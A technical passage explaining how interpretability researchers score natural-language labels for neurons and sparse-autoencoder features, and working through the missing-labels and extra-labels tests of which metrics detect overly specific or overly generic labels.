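# Testing whether neuron-explanation scores notice missing and extra concept labels

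## What a neuron label claims and how it is scored

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by computing many intermediate numbers. Training produces the rules for computing those numbers, and no engineer decides what any of them should stand for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what they stand for after training, and much of their work concerns single *units*. A unit is any part of a network that outputs one number, its activation, for each input. Neurons are units, and so are the channels of an image network once each channel's map of values is pooled into one number. The features of a sparse autoencoder are also units. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

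A *label*, also called an explanation or description, is a short text, such as "dogs", that describes what makes a unit activate. Language models now write labels in bulk. Autoencoders typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, according to *DECODE* (2026), and each feature can have several candidate labels, each with a set of scores. Nobody can check that many labels by hand, so readers rely on the scores, and it matters whether a score would fall if the label were wrong. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) proposed two tests of this. The tests damage a correct set of concept labels by deleting about half of them or by adding as many false ones.

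### The claim behind a label

When a unit is labeled "dogs", it is not obvious what would count as a mistake. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, interpret such a label strictly, to mean that the unit activates on all and only the inputs that refer to the concept. The label is then wrong if the unit stays inactive on some pictures of dogs, which violates "all", or activates on pictures of wolves, which violates "only".

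A label can do well on one half of this claim and badly on the other. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts resembling those that activate a feature, and counted how many of the new texts activated it. Among the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer. Poor texts did not explain this, since human raters judged 79 per cent of a sample of the texts that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from real activating examples, against 83 per cent for the real examples.

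None of the scores below provide evidence about whether changing the unit also changes what the network produces. That is a separate claim, for which *From Input to Output* (2026) relies on evidence from interventions on the unit.

### Two lists of numbers

Researchers test a label on a *probing dataset*, a set of inputs on which they compare the unit with its label. An input can be a whole image or passage, or a single pixel or token (a word or piece of a word). Running the network on all $n$ inputs gives the *activation vector* $a$, whose entry $a_i$ is the unit's activation on input $i$. The entry $c_i$ of the *concept vector* $c$ is 1 if input $i$ contains the concept and 0 if not. It can also be a value in between, such as the fraction of human raters who saw the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues showed that evaluation methods from 19 earlier studies, which look very different, can all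 be described as comparisons of these two vectors.

The probing dataset should not overlap with the examples used to write the label, because a label fitted to those examples will score well on them. *NeuronScope* (2026), for example, scores its labels only on held-out data.

Many scores require each activation to be marked as active or inactive. The usual method is to choose a *binarisation threshold* $\alpha$, the share of highest activations that count as active. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the top 5 per cent of activations become 1 and the rest 0. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used the top 0.5 per cent. Other researchers count everything above zero, or above some fraction of the unit's maximum. The choice can greatly change how often a unit counts as active. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) studied a neuron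 labelled "central reservation" (the strip between the two directions of a road). When any positive activation counted, the neuron was active on 85 per cent of images that showed no central reservation. With a cut-off at 60 per cent of its maximum, it was active on 3 per cent of them. By convention, a concept value between 0 and 1 counts as present if it is 0.5 or more.

The activation vector comes from running the network. The concept vector is harder to obtain, and researchers have used several sources:

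- Annotated datasets. Bau and colleagues merged existing image collections into one, Broden, in which most images have labels down to the pixel. A unit that responds to something missing from Broden's vocabulary will score badly however interpretable it is.
- Human raters. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, showed crowdworkers the 60 images that most strongly activated a unit and asked them to name the common theme and mark the images that did not fit it. This is economical, but it leaves the concept vector blank for every other image.
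- Models. In the "simulation" procedure that *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes, a language model reads the label and predicts the unit's activation at each token on a scale of 1 to 10. Those predictions serve as the concept vector. A cheaper variant asks only for a yes or no on each passage.
- Generated inputs. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit a label and had it place each one in a sentence, so that the concept is present by construction.

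### Counting agreements and errors

Take the unit's activity as the truth and the label as a prediction of it. Each input then falls into one of four cells.

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| Unit active | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Unit inactive | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

A false positive is an input where the label predicts activity but the unit is inactive. The following scores use only these counts.

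| Metric | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | $TP/(TP+FN)$ | share of active inputs that contain the concept |
| Precision | $TP/(TP+FP)$ | share of inputs containing the concept that activate the unit |
| F1 | $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$ | harmonic mean of precision and recall |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | $TP/(TP+FP+FN)$ | inputs with both activity and concept, as a share of inputs with either |
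| Accuracy | $(TP+TN)/n$ | share of inputs on which unit and label agree |
| Balanced accuracy | $\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{TP}{TP+FN}+\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right]$ | average of the agreement on active inputs and on inactive inputs |

True negatives enter only into the two kinds of accuracy. F1 and IoU use the same three counts, and a little algebra gives

$$F1 = \frac{2\,IoU}{1+IoU}.$$

F1 rises whenever IoU rises, so choosing between them changes the size of the scores but not the ranking of the labels.

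### Scores that keep graded values

Turning activations into zeros and ones throws information away, and several metrics avoid doing so on one side or both. Pearson correlation measures how closely activations and concept values rise and fall together around their own averages, $\bar a$ and $\bar c$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(c_i-\bar c)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (c_i-\bar c)^2}}.$$

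Spearman correlation is the same formula applied to ranks in place of the values themselves. Cosine similarity is Pearson correlation without the subtraction of the averages:

$$\cos(a,c) = \frac{\sum_i a_i c_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2}}.$$

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen active input $i$ has a higher concept value than a randomly chosen inactive input $j$, with ties counting half:

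$$AUC = P(c_i > c_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_i = c_j).$$

If all concept values are 0 or 1, AUC equals balanced accuracy. If $R$ is recall and $S$ is the share of inactive inputs without the concept, the formula becomes $RS + \frac{1}{2}[R(1-S)+(1-R)S]$, which simplifies to $\frac{1}{2}(R+S)$.

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, lowers a cut-off on the concept values step by step and adds up the precision $P_k$ at each step, weighted by the gain in recall:

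$$AUPRC = \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k.$$

When concept values are either 0 or 1, the sum has two steps and equals $RP + (1-R)\alpha$, where $P$ is precision and $\alpha$ is the share of active inputs.

Mean activation difference (MAD) is the average activation on the $n_1$ inputs with the concept minus the average on the $n_0$ inputs without it:

$$MAD = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{c_i=1} a_i - \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{c_i=0} a_i.$$

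Weighted pointwise mutual information (WPMI) sums $\log c_i - \lambda \log \bar c$ over the active inputs. It favours labels with high concept values on those inputs, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly it penalises concepts that are common across all inputs.

### Precision and recall trade places between papers

We could instead treat the concept as the truth and measure how well the unit detects it. True positives and true negatives stay the same, but false positives and false negatives swap, and so do precision and recall. Researchers use both framings, often without saying which.

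Huang and colleagues and Oikarinen and colleagues treat the unit as the ground truth. Dalal and colleagues instead treat the concept as the ground truth, as do Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, so the same three researchers used both conventions in papers published in one year. For autoencoder features, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) uses "specificity" to mean that the concept is reliably present in text that activates a feature, and "sensitivity" to mean that the feature reliably activates on text that fits its label. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity harder to measure because it is difficult to generate text about a concept in an unbiased way.

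| Source | Is the concept present when the unit is active? | Is the unit active when the concept is present? |
|---|---|---|
| Oikarinen and colleagues | recall | precision |
| Huang and colleagues | recall | precision |
| Yan and colleagues | precision | recall |
| Dalal and colleagues | precision | recall |
| Zhou and colleagues | precision | (not measured) |
| Templeton and colleagues | specificity | sensitivity |
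| Tian and colleagues | (not measured) | sensitivity |

Because of this confusion, the phrase "high recall and low precision" can describe two opposite errors in a label. Dalal and colleagues found that their neurons had high recall and low precision, meaning that the neurons activated on most images with the concept and on many others besides, so the label covered too little. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the phrase for the labels that automatic pipelines tend to write, which cover too much. In its example, a feature activates on "Tom" only after "Hello", but the label mentions only "Tom".

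From here on, recall is the share of active inputs that contain the concept, and precision is the share of inputs containing the concept that activate the unit. Balanced accuracy, AUC and AUPRC also depend on whether the unit or the concept is treated as the truth. The formulas above use the unit, and the versions that use the concept have the prefix "inverse", as in inverse AUC.

### A neuron that activates on pets

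Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the difference with six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary neuron activates only on the first three, so its activation vector is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and its correct label is "pet". The concept vector is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) for the label "dog", (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) for "cat" and (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) for "animal". The formulas give these scores.

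| Label | TP | FP | FN | TN | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| cat | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| pet | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Recall gives "animal" the same score as "pet", because every image that activates the neuron shows an animal and recall doesn't count the inactive images of the bear, the monkey and the flamingo. Precision gives "dog" and "cat" the same score as "pet", because every dog and every cat activates the neuron and precision doesn't count the active images that a label leaves out. IoU is 1 only for "pet", and both IoU and F1 rank the labels "pet", "dog", "animal" and "cat", from best to worst. Pearson correlation is 1 for "pet", 0.71 for "dog" and 0.45 for "cat". It is undefined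 for "animal", because a concept present in every input does not vary and the formula divides by zero.

Accuracy also singles out "pet" here, but the example is easy for it because half of the images activate the neuron. Real units can be far more selective. In the smallest autoencoder of Templeton and colleagues, which has about a million features, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, so the average feature was active on less than 0.03 per cent of tokens.

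The label "animal" is too generic because it covers inputs that do not activate the unit. These false positives lower precision. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives a real example from Neuronpedia, a public website of feature labels. The site's label for one feature was, in essence, web development instructions, but texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature. It responded to something narrower, the programming language Dart.

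"Dog" and "cat" are too specific because the unit also activates on inputs outside each label, and these false negatives lower recall. Templeton and colleagues might have made this error if they had labelled a feature "typos in code" after seeing it activate on a misspelt variable name in Python. Further checks showed that it also activated on similar bugs in two other programming languages, on division by zero and on invalid input to a function. It did not activate on the same misspelling in ordinary English, so the label "typos" would have wrongly included errors in prose as well as missing the division by zero.

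## How to run the missing labels and extra labels tests

In the pet neuron example, recall could not separate "pet" from "animal", and precision could not separate "pet" from "dog". Oikarinen and colleagues test for the same faults on real units by randomly removing labels from the correct concept vector or adding labels to it, so they don't need a list of broader and narrower concepts for every label. Removing labels makes the concept too specific and adding them makes it too generic, so a reliable metric should score both altered versions below the original.

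### The idea's origin in saliency maps

Oikarinen and colleagues took the idea of such a check from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). A saliency map highlights the parts of an input, usually an image, that matter most to a network's output. Adebayo and colleagues compared a trained network's maps before and after replacing its weights with random ones. In a second test, they trained one copy of a network on correct labels and another on shuffled labels, then compared the two copies' maps. A map that stays the same in either test cannot explain what the network learned. Guided Backpropagation, a popular way of making saliency maps, gave almost the same maps however many layers the researchers randomised. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. Maps made from plain gradients changed, so that method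 passed.

Failing a check of this kind is good reason to reject a method, but passing is only weak evidence that the method works. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reported that the results of the weight test depend on the data, and that Guided Backpropagation passes a version with specially built tasks. According to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), even maps made of random noise score well, because any change in the map improves the score.

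The label tests alter the concept vector and leave the network and its activations unchanged. They test the metric that compares the activations with the concept vector, and to pass, its score has to fall. A metric that returned random numbers would give a lower score on only about half of the units, so it would fail both tests. Even so, Oikarinen and colleagues treat passing as necessary but not sufficient for a metric to be reliable.

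### The procedure

Let $n$ be the number of inputs in the probing dataset and $|c|$ the number that contain the concept. Every concept value must be 0 or 1. The steps are the same for any metric $s$.

1. Choose a set of units $K$, each with a trusted label. The output neurons of an image classifier are the easiest case, because each corresponds to one class and the dataset records which images belong to it.
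2. Compute the score $s(a,c)$ of each unit's activation vector against its correct concept vector.
3. Damage the concept vector. For the *missing labels test*, change each 1 to 0 with probability 0.5. For the *extra labels test*, keep every 1 and change each 0 to 1 with probability $|c|/(n-|c|)$.
4. Compute the score again with the damaged vector $c'$. The activations stay as they were.
5. Rescale both scores so that the metric runs from 0 to 1. Pearson correlation $r$, which runs from −1 to 1, becomes $(r+1)/2$, and this halves any fall.
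6. Subtract the first score from the second to get $\Delta s$, and count a fall only if $\Delta s$ is below −0.001.
7. Compute the *decrease accuracy*, the share of units whose score fell:

$$\text{decrease accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of units in } K \text{ with } \Delta s < -0.001}{\text{number of units in } K}.$$

The extra labels test adds a false label to each of the $n-|c|$ inputs without the concept with probability $|c|/(n-|c|)$. This adds $|c|$ false labels on average, doubling the total. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the test only works for concepts present in at most half of the inputs.

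$\Delta s$ is defined as an average over all possible random deletions or additions of labels, but Oikarinen and colleagues mostly used a single random draw per unit.

A metric passes if its decrease accuracy is above 90 per cent in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues apply this rule to real units, using the average over eight experimental settings. They also apply it separately to ideal neurons, which are hypothetical units that are active exactly when their concept is present. On the paper's project page, they give a stricter rule that requires 90 per cent in each setting. IoU, F1 and AUPRC all fall short of 90 per cent on the missing labels test in one of the eight settings, so only Pearson correlation and cosine similarity would pass under the stricter rule.

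### A worked example

Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs contain the concept, and the unit is active on 80 of those 100 and on 20 of the rest. Its label is good but imperfect, as is usual for real units.

The missing labels test removes about half of the 100 labels. On average, 40 of the removed labels belong to inputs that activate the unit, and these inputs change from true positives to false negatives. The other 10 belong to inputs that do not activate it, and these change from false positives to true negatives.

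In the extra labels test, each of the 9,900 inputs without the concept gains a false label with probability 100/9,900, or about 1 per cent. Only 20 of those inputs activate the unit, so in about four draws out of five, every false label goes to an input that doesn't activate it. The last row of the table shows such a draw, with exactly 100 added labels.

| Concept vector | TP | FP | FN | TN | Recall | Precision | IoU |
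|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 | 20 | 20 | 9,880 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Half the labels deleted | 40 | 10 | 60 | 9,890 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Labels doubled | 80 | 120 | 20 | 9,780 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Recall halves when labels are removed and stays at 0.80 when false labels are added. It can never fall in the extra labels test, because adding a label to an active input raises recall and adding one to an inactive input doesn't change it. Its decrease accuracy on that test is therefore 0 per cent for any set of units.

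Precision shows the opposite pattern. On average, deletion removes true and false positives in equal proportion and leaves precision at 0.80, but a single random draw will rarely remove exactly 40 true positives and 10 false positives. In this example, precision typically moves by about 0.04 in either direction, far more than the margin of 0.001. Across many such units, it falls on nearly half and rises on nearly half. A decrease accuracy a little below 50 per cent is therefore a sign that the damage has no systematic effect on the score, not a partial pass.

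IoU falls from 0.67 to 0.36 in both tests.

### Why the size of the fall does not count

Decrease accuracy counts a fall of 0.3 the same as a fall of 0.002. Oikarinen and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a score is meant to rank the correct label above the wrong ones, and any consistent fall achieves that.

A test that rewarded larger falls would score IoU higher than F1, even though the two metrics always rank labels identically. In the example, F1 falls by 0.27 in both tests, from 0.80 to 0.53, while IoU falls by 0.30. If the falls were averaged over units, large falls on a few units could also hide the fact that the score did not fall on the rest.

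A pass does not guarantee that small score differences are reliable in practice. A metric whose score always fell by 0.002 would pass perfectly, but errors in the concept labels could easily change the score by more than that.

### Why the starting label must be correct

Both tests assume that removing or adding labels makes the concept a worse match for the unit. If the match was poor to begin with, a false label added at random may be assigned to an input that activates the unit, which should raise the score.

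Oikarinen and colleagues worked out when this happens. Suppose that a share $q$ of the inputs without the concept gain a label. On average, $q \cdot FN$ of the new labels land on active inputs and become true positives, while $q \cdot TN$ land on inactive inputs and become false positives. IoU changes to

$$IoU' = \frac{TP + q\,FN}{TP + FP + FN + q\,TN},$$

which is higher than before if

$$\frac{FN}{TN} > \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}.$$

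The right-hand side is the original IoU. The left-hand side is the odds that a label placed at random on an unlabelled input will hit an active one. For F1 the condition is

$$\frac{2FN}{FN+TN} > \frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN},$$

where the right-hand side is the original F1. Since F1 rises exactly when IoU rises, the two inequalities are the same condition in different forms.

In the worked example the odds are 20/9,880, or 0.002, far below the IoU of 0.67, so added labels lower the score. Now suppose a unit is active on 2,000 of the 10,000 inputs and its label covers only 100 inputs, 60 of which activate it. IoU is 60/2,040, or 0.029, and the odds are 1,940/7,960, or 0.24. Doubling the labels puts about 20 of the new ones on active inputs and raises IoU to 0.038. IoU should rise here, because the label had missed nearly all the inputs that activate the unit and random additions recover some of them,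 but the extra labels test would count the rise against IoU. Anyone running the test can identify such units beforehand by comparing $FN/TN$ with IoU.

Precision, by contrast, rises on average only if unlabelled inputs activate the unit more often than labelled ones do, which requires a much worse label. In the case just described, precision falls from 0.60 to 0.40 while IoU rises.

This problem affects the missing labels test less. Deleting part of a label lowers its IoU and F1 on average if the label overlaps with the unit's activity at all. But accuracy rises if the label has more false positives than true positives, because deleting half of it removes more errors than it creates.

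Unlike output neurons, neurons in the middle of a network don't come with a correct label. Oikarinen and colleagues chose a label for each from the dataset's classes and broader groups of classes, taking the one with the highest IoU when the top 0.5 per cent of activations counted as active. That label may still describe the neuron poorly. Choosing labels by IoU also makes the test somewhat easier for IoU than for the other metrics, so the output neurons give cleaner evidence.

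Sampling error is a further reason for caution, since the label that scores best on one probing dataset may not be the best on other data. Yan and colleagues derived a limit on the loss. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen label's IoU on the whole population of inputs falls short of the best candidate's by no more than

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $|C|$ is the number of candidate labels and $m$ is the number of inputs on which the unit is active or the concept is present. The result assumes a fixed list of candidates and inputs drawn independently from that population. With 1,400 candidates, $m = 300$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is 0.27, which is too loose to be reassuring. With $m = 3{,}000$ it is 0.085. For rare concepts, then, a trusted starting label may require a very large probing dataset, and no amount of data helps if the list contains no good candidate.

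### How much the settings matter

Halving, doubling and the margin of 0.001 are arbitrary choices. Oikarinen and colleagues varied them on one network, ViT-B/16, an image classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. They used its 1,000 output neurons and about 400 more units they built to represent superclasses, which are broader groups of classes.

The first experiment varied how many labels were removed or added. The table gives the decrease accuracy, in per cent, for different shares of labels kept in the missing labels test and for different multiples of the original number of labels in the extra labels test.

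| Metric | Missing: 0.33 kept | 0.5 kept | 0.75 kept | Extra: 1.33 times | 2 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| IoU | 96.8 | 95.3 | 92.4 | 99.3 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Recall | 99.6 | 95.9 | 75.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WPMI | 99.6 | 95.9 | 75.3 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| AUC | 98.7 | 95.3 | 76.3 | 17.0 | 30.2 | 59.3 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99.5 | 95.9 | 75.2 | 9.2 | 24.0 | 63.6 |
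| Accuracy | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.2 | 63.1 | 99.9 |

Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that the amount of damage does not affect which metrics pass. That holds for the five metrics they recommend (F1, IoU, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC), which stay above 90 per cent throughout, but it is too strong for the individual tests. When three quarters of the labels remain, recall, WPMI, AUC and balanced accuracy drop below 90 per cent on the missing labels test. Accuracy fails the extra labels test at the standard settings but passes when the labels triple. Most of these changes don't affect whether a metric passes both tests, because it fails the other one anyway. The exception in the table is WPMI, which passes both tests at the standard settings but fails the missing labels test under the milder damage.

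The drop in recall probably reflects the small number of active inputs more than any bias in the metric. Recall falls whenever at least one active input loses its label. If only five inputs counted as active for each unit, all five would keep their labels 3 per cent of the time when half the labels are removed, and 24 per cent of the time when a quarter are removed. The observed failure rates of 4 and 25 per cent are close to these figures.

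The second experiment changed the margin that a fall in score must exceed. It used new random draws, so its figures for a margin of 0.001 differ slightly from those above.

| Metric | Missing: 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Extra: 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| IoU | 96.7 | 95.4 | 92.5 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 97.9 |
| Balanced accuracy | 97.1 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 99.8 | 23.1 | 3.8 |
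| Accuracy | 66.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 61.5 | 6.3 |
| AUC | 96.2 | 95.9 | 95.2 | 84.8 | 29.3 | 11.6 |
| Inverse AUC | 78.4 | 21.4 | 3.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Spearman correlation | 63.7 | 53.9 | 5.9 | 48.9 | 37.1 | 1.3 |

The five recommended metrics again stay above 90 per cent, but balanced accuracy passes both tests at the smallest margin. The margin matters because each ImageNet class covers only 0.1 per cent of the images. Doubling a class's labels therefore creates errors on another 0.1 per cent and lowers accuracy by about 0.001, which is right at the standard margin. Balanced accuracy averages the agreement on inactive inputs, which falls by about 0.001, with the agreement on active inputs, which hardly changes. It falls by about 0.0005, too little for the standard margin but enough for a margin of 0.0001. Tripling the labels doubles both falls, so accuracy easily exceeds the standard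 margin, and balanced accuracy reaches it on about as many units as accuracy did with doubled labels.

Even with a smaller margin, balanced accuracy fails if the concept is rare enough. For a concept present in one input out of 10,000, its score would drop by only about 0.00005. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore suggest a definition with no fixed margin, under which a metric passes if its score drops by more than some positive amount, however small, that is the same for every activation frequency. Applying this definition requires a formula for the expected drop, which they have only for metrics based on the four counts.

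Another option is to set the margin based on measurement noise. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, adapts the corruption check to a method that measures how strongly each neuron of a code-writing model responds to a programming construct, such as a loop. The method compares prompts that contain the construct with prompts in which the same word plays another role. Wilam shuffles the prompts between the two groups, repeats the calculation, and accepts the real result only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of the shuffled results.

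## Predicting the result for a neuron that matches its label exactly

When a real unit's score barely changes in one of the tests, the cause may be the metric or a poor starting label. Oikarinen and colleagues rule out the second explanation by calculating the test results for an ideal neuron, which outputs 1 when its concept is present and 0 when it is absent. All the scores computed from the four counts then start at 1. The only remaining variable is the *activation frequency* $\gamma$, the share of inputs that contain the concept and so activate the neuron.

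### The change in each score

The table gives the four counts as shares of all inputs. These shares are averages over random draws, but with many inputs a single draw is close to the average.

| Concept vector | TP | FP | FN | TN | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | $\gamma$ | 0 | 0 | $1-\gamma$ | 1 | 1 |
| Half the labels deleted | $\gamma/2$ | 0 | $\gamma/2$ | $1-\gamma$ | 0.5 | 1 |
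| Labels doubled | $\gamma$ | $\gamma$ | 0 | $1-2\gamma$ | 1 | 0.5 |

Deleting half the labels turns half the true positives into false negatives. Every remaining label is still on an active input, so precision stays at 1 while recall halves. Doubling the labels turns a share $\gamma$ of all inputs from true negatives into false positives. Every active input keeps its label, so recall stays at 1 while precision halves.

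The other changes follow by putting these counts into the formulas. F1 falls to the same value in both tests:

$$\frac{2(\gamma/2)}{2(\gamma/2)+\gamma/2} = \frac{2}{3}, \qquad \frac{2\gamma}{2\gamma+\gamma} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

IoU also falls by the same amount in both tests, to $(\gamma/2)/\gamma = 0.5$ in the missing labels test and $\gamma/(2\gamma) = 0.5$ in the extra labels test. $\gamma$ cancels in both metrics, so the result is the same for common and rare concepts.

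It does not cancel in accuracy, which is $TP + TN$ when the counts are shares. Accuracy becomes $1-\gamma/2$ after the deletions and $1-\gamma$ after the additions. Balanced accuracy averages the agreement on active inputs with the agreement on inactive inputs, which gives

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{2}+1\right] = 0.75, \qquad \frac{1}{2}\left[1+\frac{1-2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right] = 1-\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}.$$

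Subtracting the starting score of 1 gives the predicted changes.

| Metric | Missing labels test | Extra labels test |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | $-0.5$ | $0$ |
| Precision | $0$ | $-0.5$ |
| F1 | $-1/3$ | $-1/3$ |
| IoU | $-0.5$ | $-0.5$ |
| Accuracy | $-\gamma/2$ | $-\gamma$ |
| Balanced accuracy | $-0.25$ | $-\gamma/(2(1-\gamma))$ |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | $-\gamma/(2(2-\gamma))$ | $-0.25$ |

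Random deletion lowers precision nearly half the time on a real neuron. An ideal neuron has no false positives, so its precision is 1 in every draw and the decrease accuracy is 0 per cent.

If the missing labels test deletes a share $p$ of the labels, IoU falls by $p$ and accuracy by $p\gamma$. If the extra labels test adds $p$ false labels for every correct one, IoU falls by $p/(1+p)$ and accuracy again by $p\gamma$. A larger $p$ makes accuracy fall further at any given concept frequency $\gamma$, but for any fixed $p$ the fall approaches zero as the concept becomes rarer.

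### Why rare concepts cause most of the failures

Here are the same predictions at four frequencies, with Pearson correlation (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) added for comparison.

| Metric | Test | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | both | −0.5000 | −0.5000 | −0.5000 | −0.5000 |
| Pearson correlation | missing | −0.1559 | −0.1473 | −0.1465 | −0.1465 |
| Pearson correlation | extra | −0.1667 | −0.1482 | −0.1466 | −0.1465 |
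| Accuracy | missing | −0.0500 | −0.0050 | −0.0005 | −0.00005 |
| Accuracy | extra | −0.1000 | −0.0100 | −0.0010 | −0.0001 |
| Balanced accuracy and AUC | missing | −0.2500 | −0.2500 | −0.2500 | −0.2500 |
| Balanced accuracy and AUC | extra | −0.0556 | −0.0051 | −0.0005 | −0.00005 |

If 1,000 of a million inputs contain the concept, doubling the number of positive labels adds 1,000 false ones, so half of the positive labels are wrong. Accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.999, because it also includes the 998,000 true negatives.

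Balanced accuracy was designed for imbalanced data, and it does detect missing labels. All 500 deleted labels belong to the 1,000 active inputs, so agreement within that group drops by half. Balanced accuracy barely changes in the extra labels test, however, because the 1,000 false labels all go to the 999,000 inactive inputs. AUC equals balanced accuracy when concept values are 0 or 1, so it gives the same results.

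Inverse balanced accuracy groups the inputs by concept instead of by activity, and it has the opposite weakness of barely reacting to missing labels when the concept is rare. Added labels make up half of the enlarged concept group, which lowers agreement there to 50 per cent. Deleted labels move 500 active inputs into the group without the concept, but agreement there barely falls because the group also contains 999,000 inputs that really do lack it. Inverse AUC equals inverse balanced accuracy for an ideal neuron. Mean activation difference (MAD) equals twice inverse balanced accuracy minus 1, so it has the same weakness.

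In general, an error lowers a score noticeably only if the metric measures it as a share of a group about as small as the concept itself. IoU, F1 and precision always do this, since their formulas don't include true negatives. Precision still fails, as recall does, because each ignores one kind of error, however rare or common the concept is.

Oikarinen and colleagues checked the predictions by simulation, at the four frequencies in the table and at 49.9 per cent, with 1,000 runs of 500,000 inputs each. To pass on ideal neurons, a metric needs a decrease accuracy above 90 per cent at every frequency. The simulated changes match the formulas for all seven metrics based on the four counts. In the extra labels test, balanced accuracy fell in every run at the three highest frequencies and in no run at the two lowest. This is because its predicted fall is smaller than the margin of 0.001 when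 fewer than about 0.2 per cent of inputs contain the concept. The paper's average of 60 per cent for balanced accuracy therefore depends on which frequencies were tested, and adding rarer concepts would lower it. Accuracy fell in 48 per cent of runs of the same test at a frequency of 0.1 per cent, where its predicted fall equals the margin.

Real units can easily be this rare. In the smallest autoencoder of Templeton and colleagues, the average feature was active at most 0.03 per cent of the time. For a unit active 0.03 per cent of the time, doubling the labels would lower accuracy by 0.0003 and balanced accuracy by 0.00015.

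Combining the two versions of balanced accuracy works because they have opposite weaknesses. For a very rare concept, one of them drops to 0.75 in each test while the other stays near 1, so their harmonic mean drops to about 0.86. F1 is also a harmonic mean, of recall and precision. In simulations, the combined balanced accuracy passed both tests at every frequency. Combining recall with AUC did not help in the extra labels test, because neither falls enough when the concept is rare.

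Doubling the labels doubles the average concept value, which lowers each active input's contribution to WPMI by $\lambda \log 2$. This drop is the same for common and rare concepts. WPMI passed on ideal neurons, but a small enough $\lambda$ would bring the drop below any fixed margin.

### A discrepancy in the published AUC figures

In the extra labels test, the paper's simulated change in AUC does not match its formula. At a frequency of 10 per cent, the false labels cover 0.1/0.9, or 11.1 per cent, of the inactive inputs. An active input therefore has a higher concept value than a randomly chosen inactive one 88.9 per cent of the time and ties with it the rest of the time. The formula gives ties half credit, so AUC should be 0.9444, a change of −0.0556, but the simulated change is −0.0844.

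At 49.9 per cent the reported change is −0.7562, which would put AUC at 0.24. The formula cannot give an AUC below 0.5 here. Every active input still has a concept value of 1, so no inactive input can have a higher one, and AUC would be 0.5 even if every comparison were a tie.

The treatment of ties is a plausible cause. The reported changes lie about halfway between those expected if ties get half credit and those expected if they get none, and *ppAURORA* (2021) describes a common way of computing AUC in which the order of tied samples affects the result. Nothing in the paper confirms that this happened. The verdict is the same either way, because both sets of figures are below the margin at frequencies of 0.1 and 0.01 per cent.

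### Why Pearson correlation and cosine similarity survive

Pearson correlation uses every input, including the true negatives, so it might seem to have the same problem as accuracy. To see why it does not, it helps to write it in terms of counts. For two vectors of zeros and ones, Pearson correlation equals a statistic called the phi coefficient, as *smartcor* (2026) proves. If $n_a = TP+FN$ is the number of active inputs and $n_c = TP+FP$ is the number labelled with the concept, phi is

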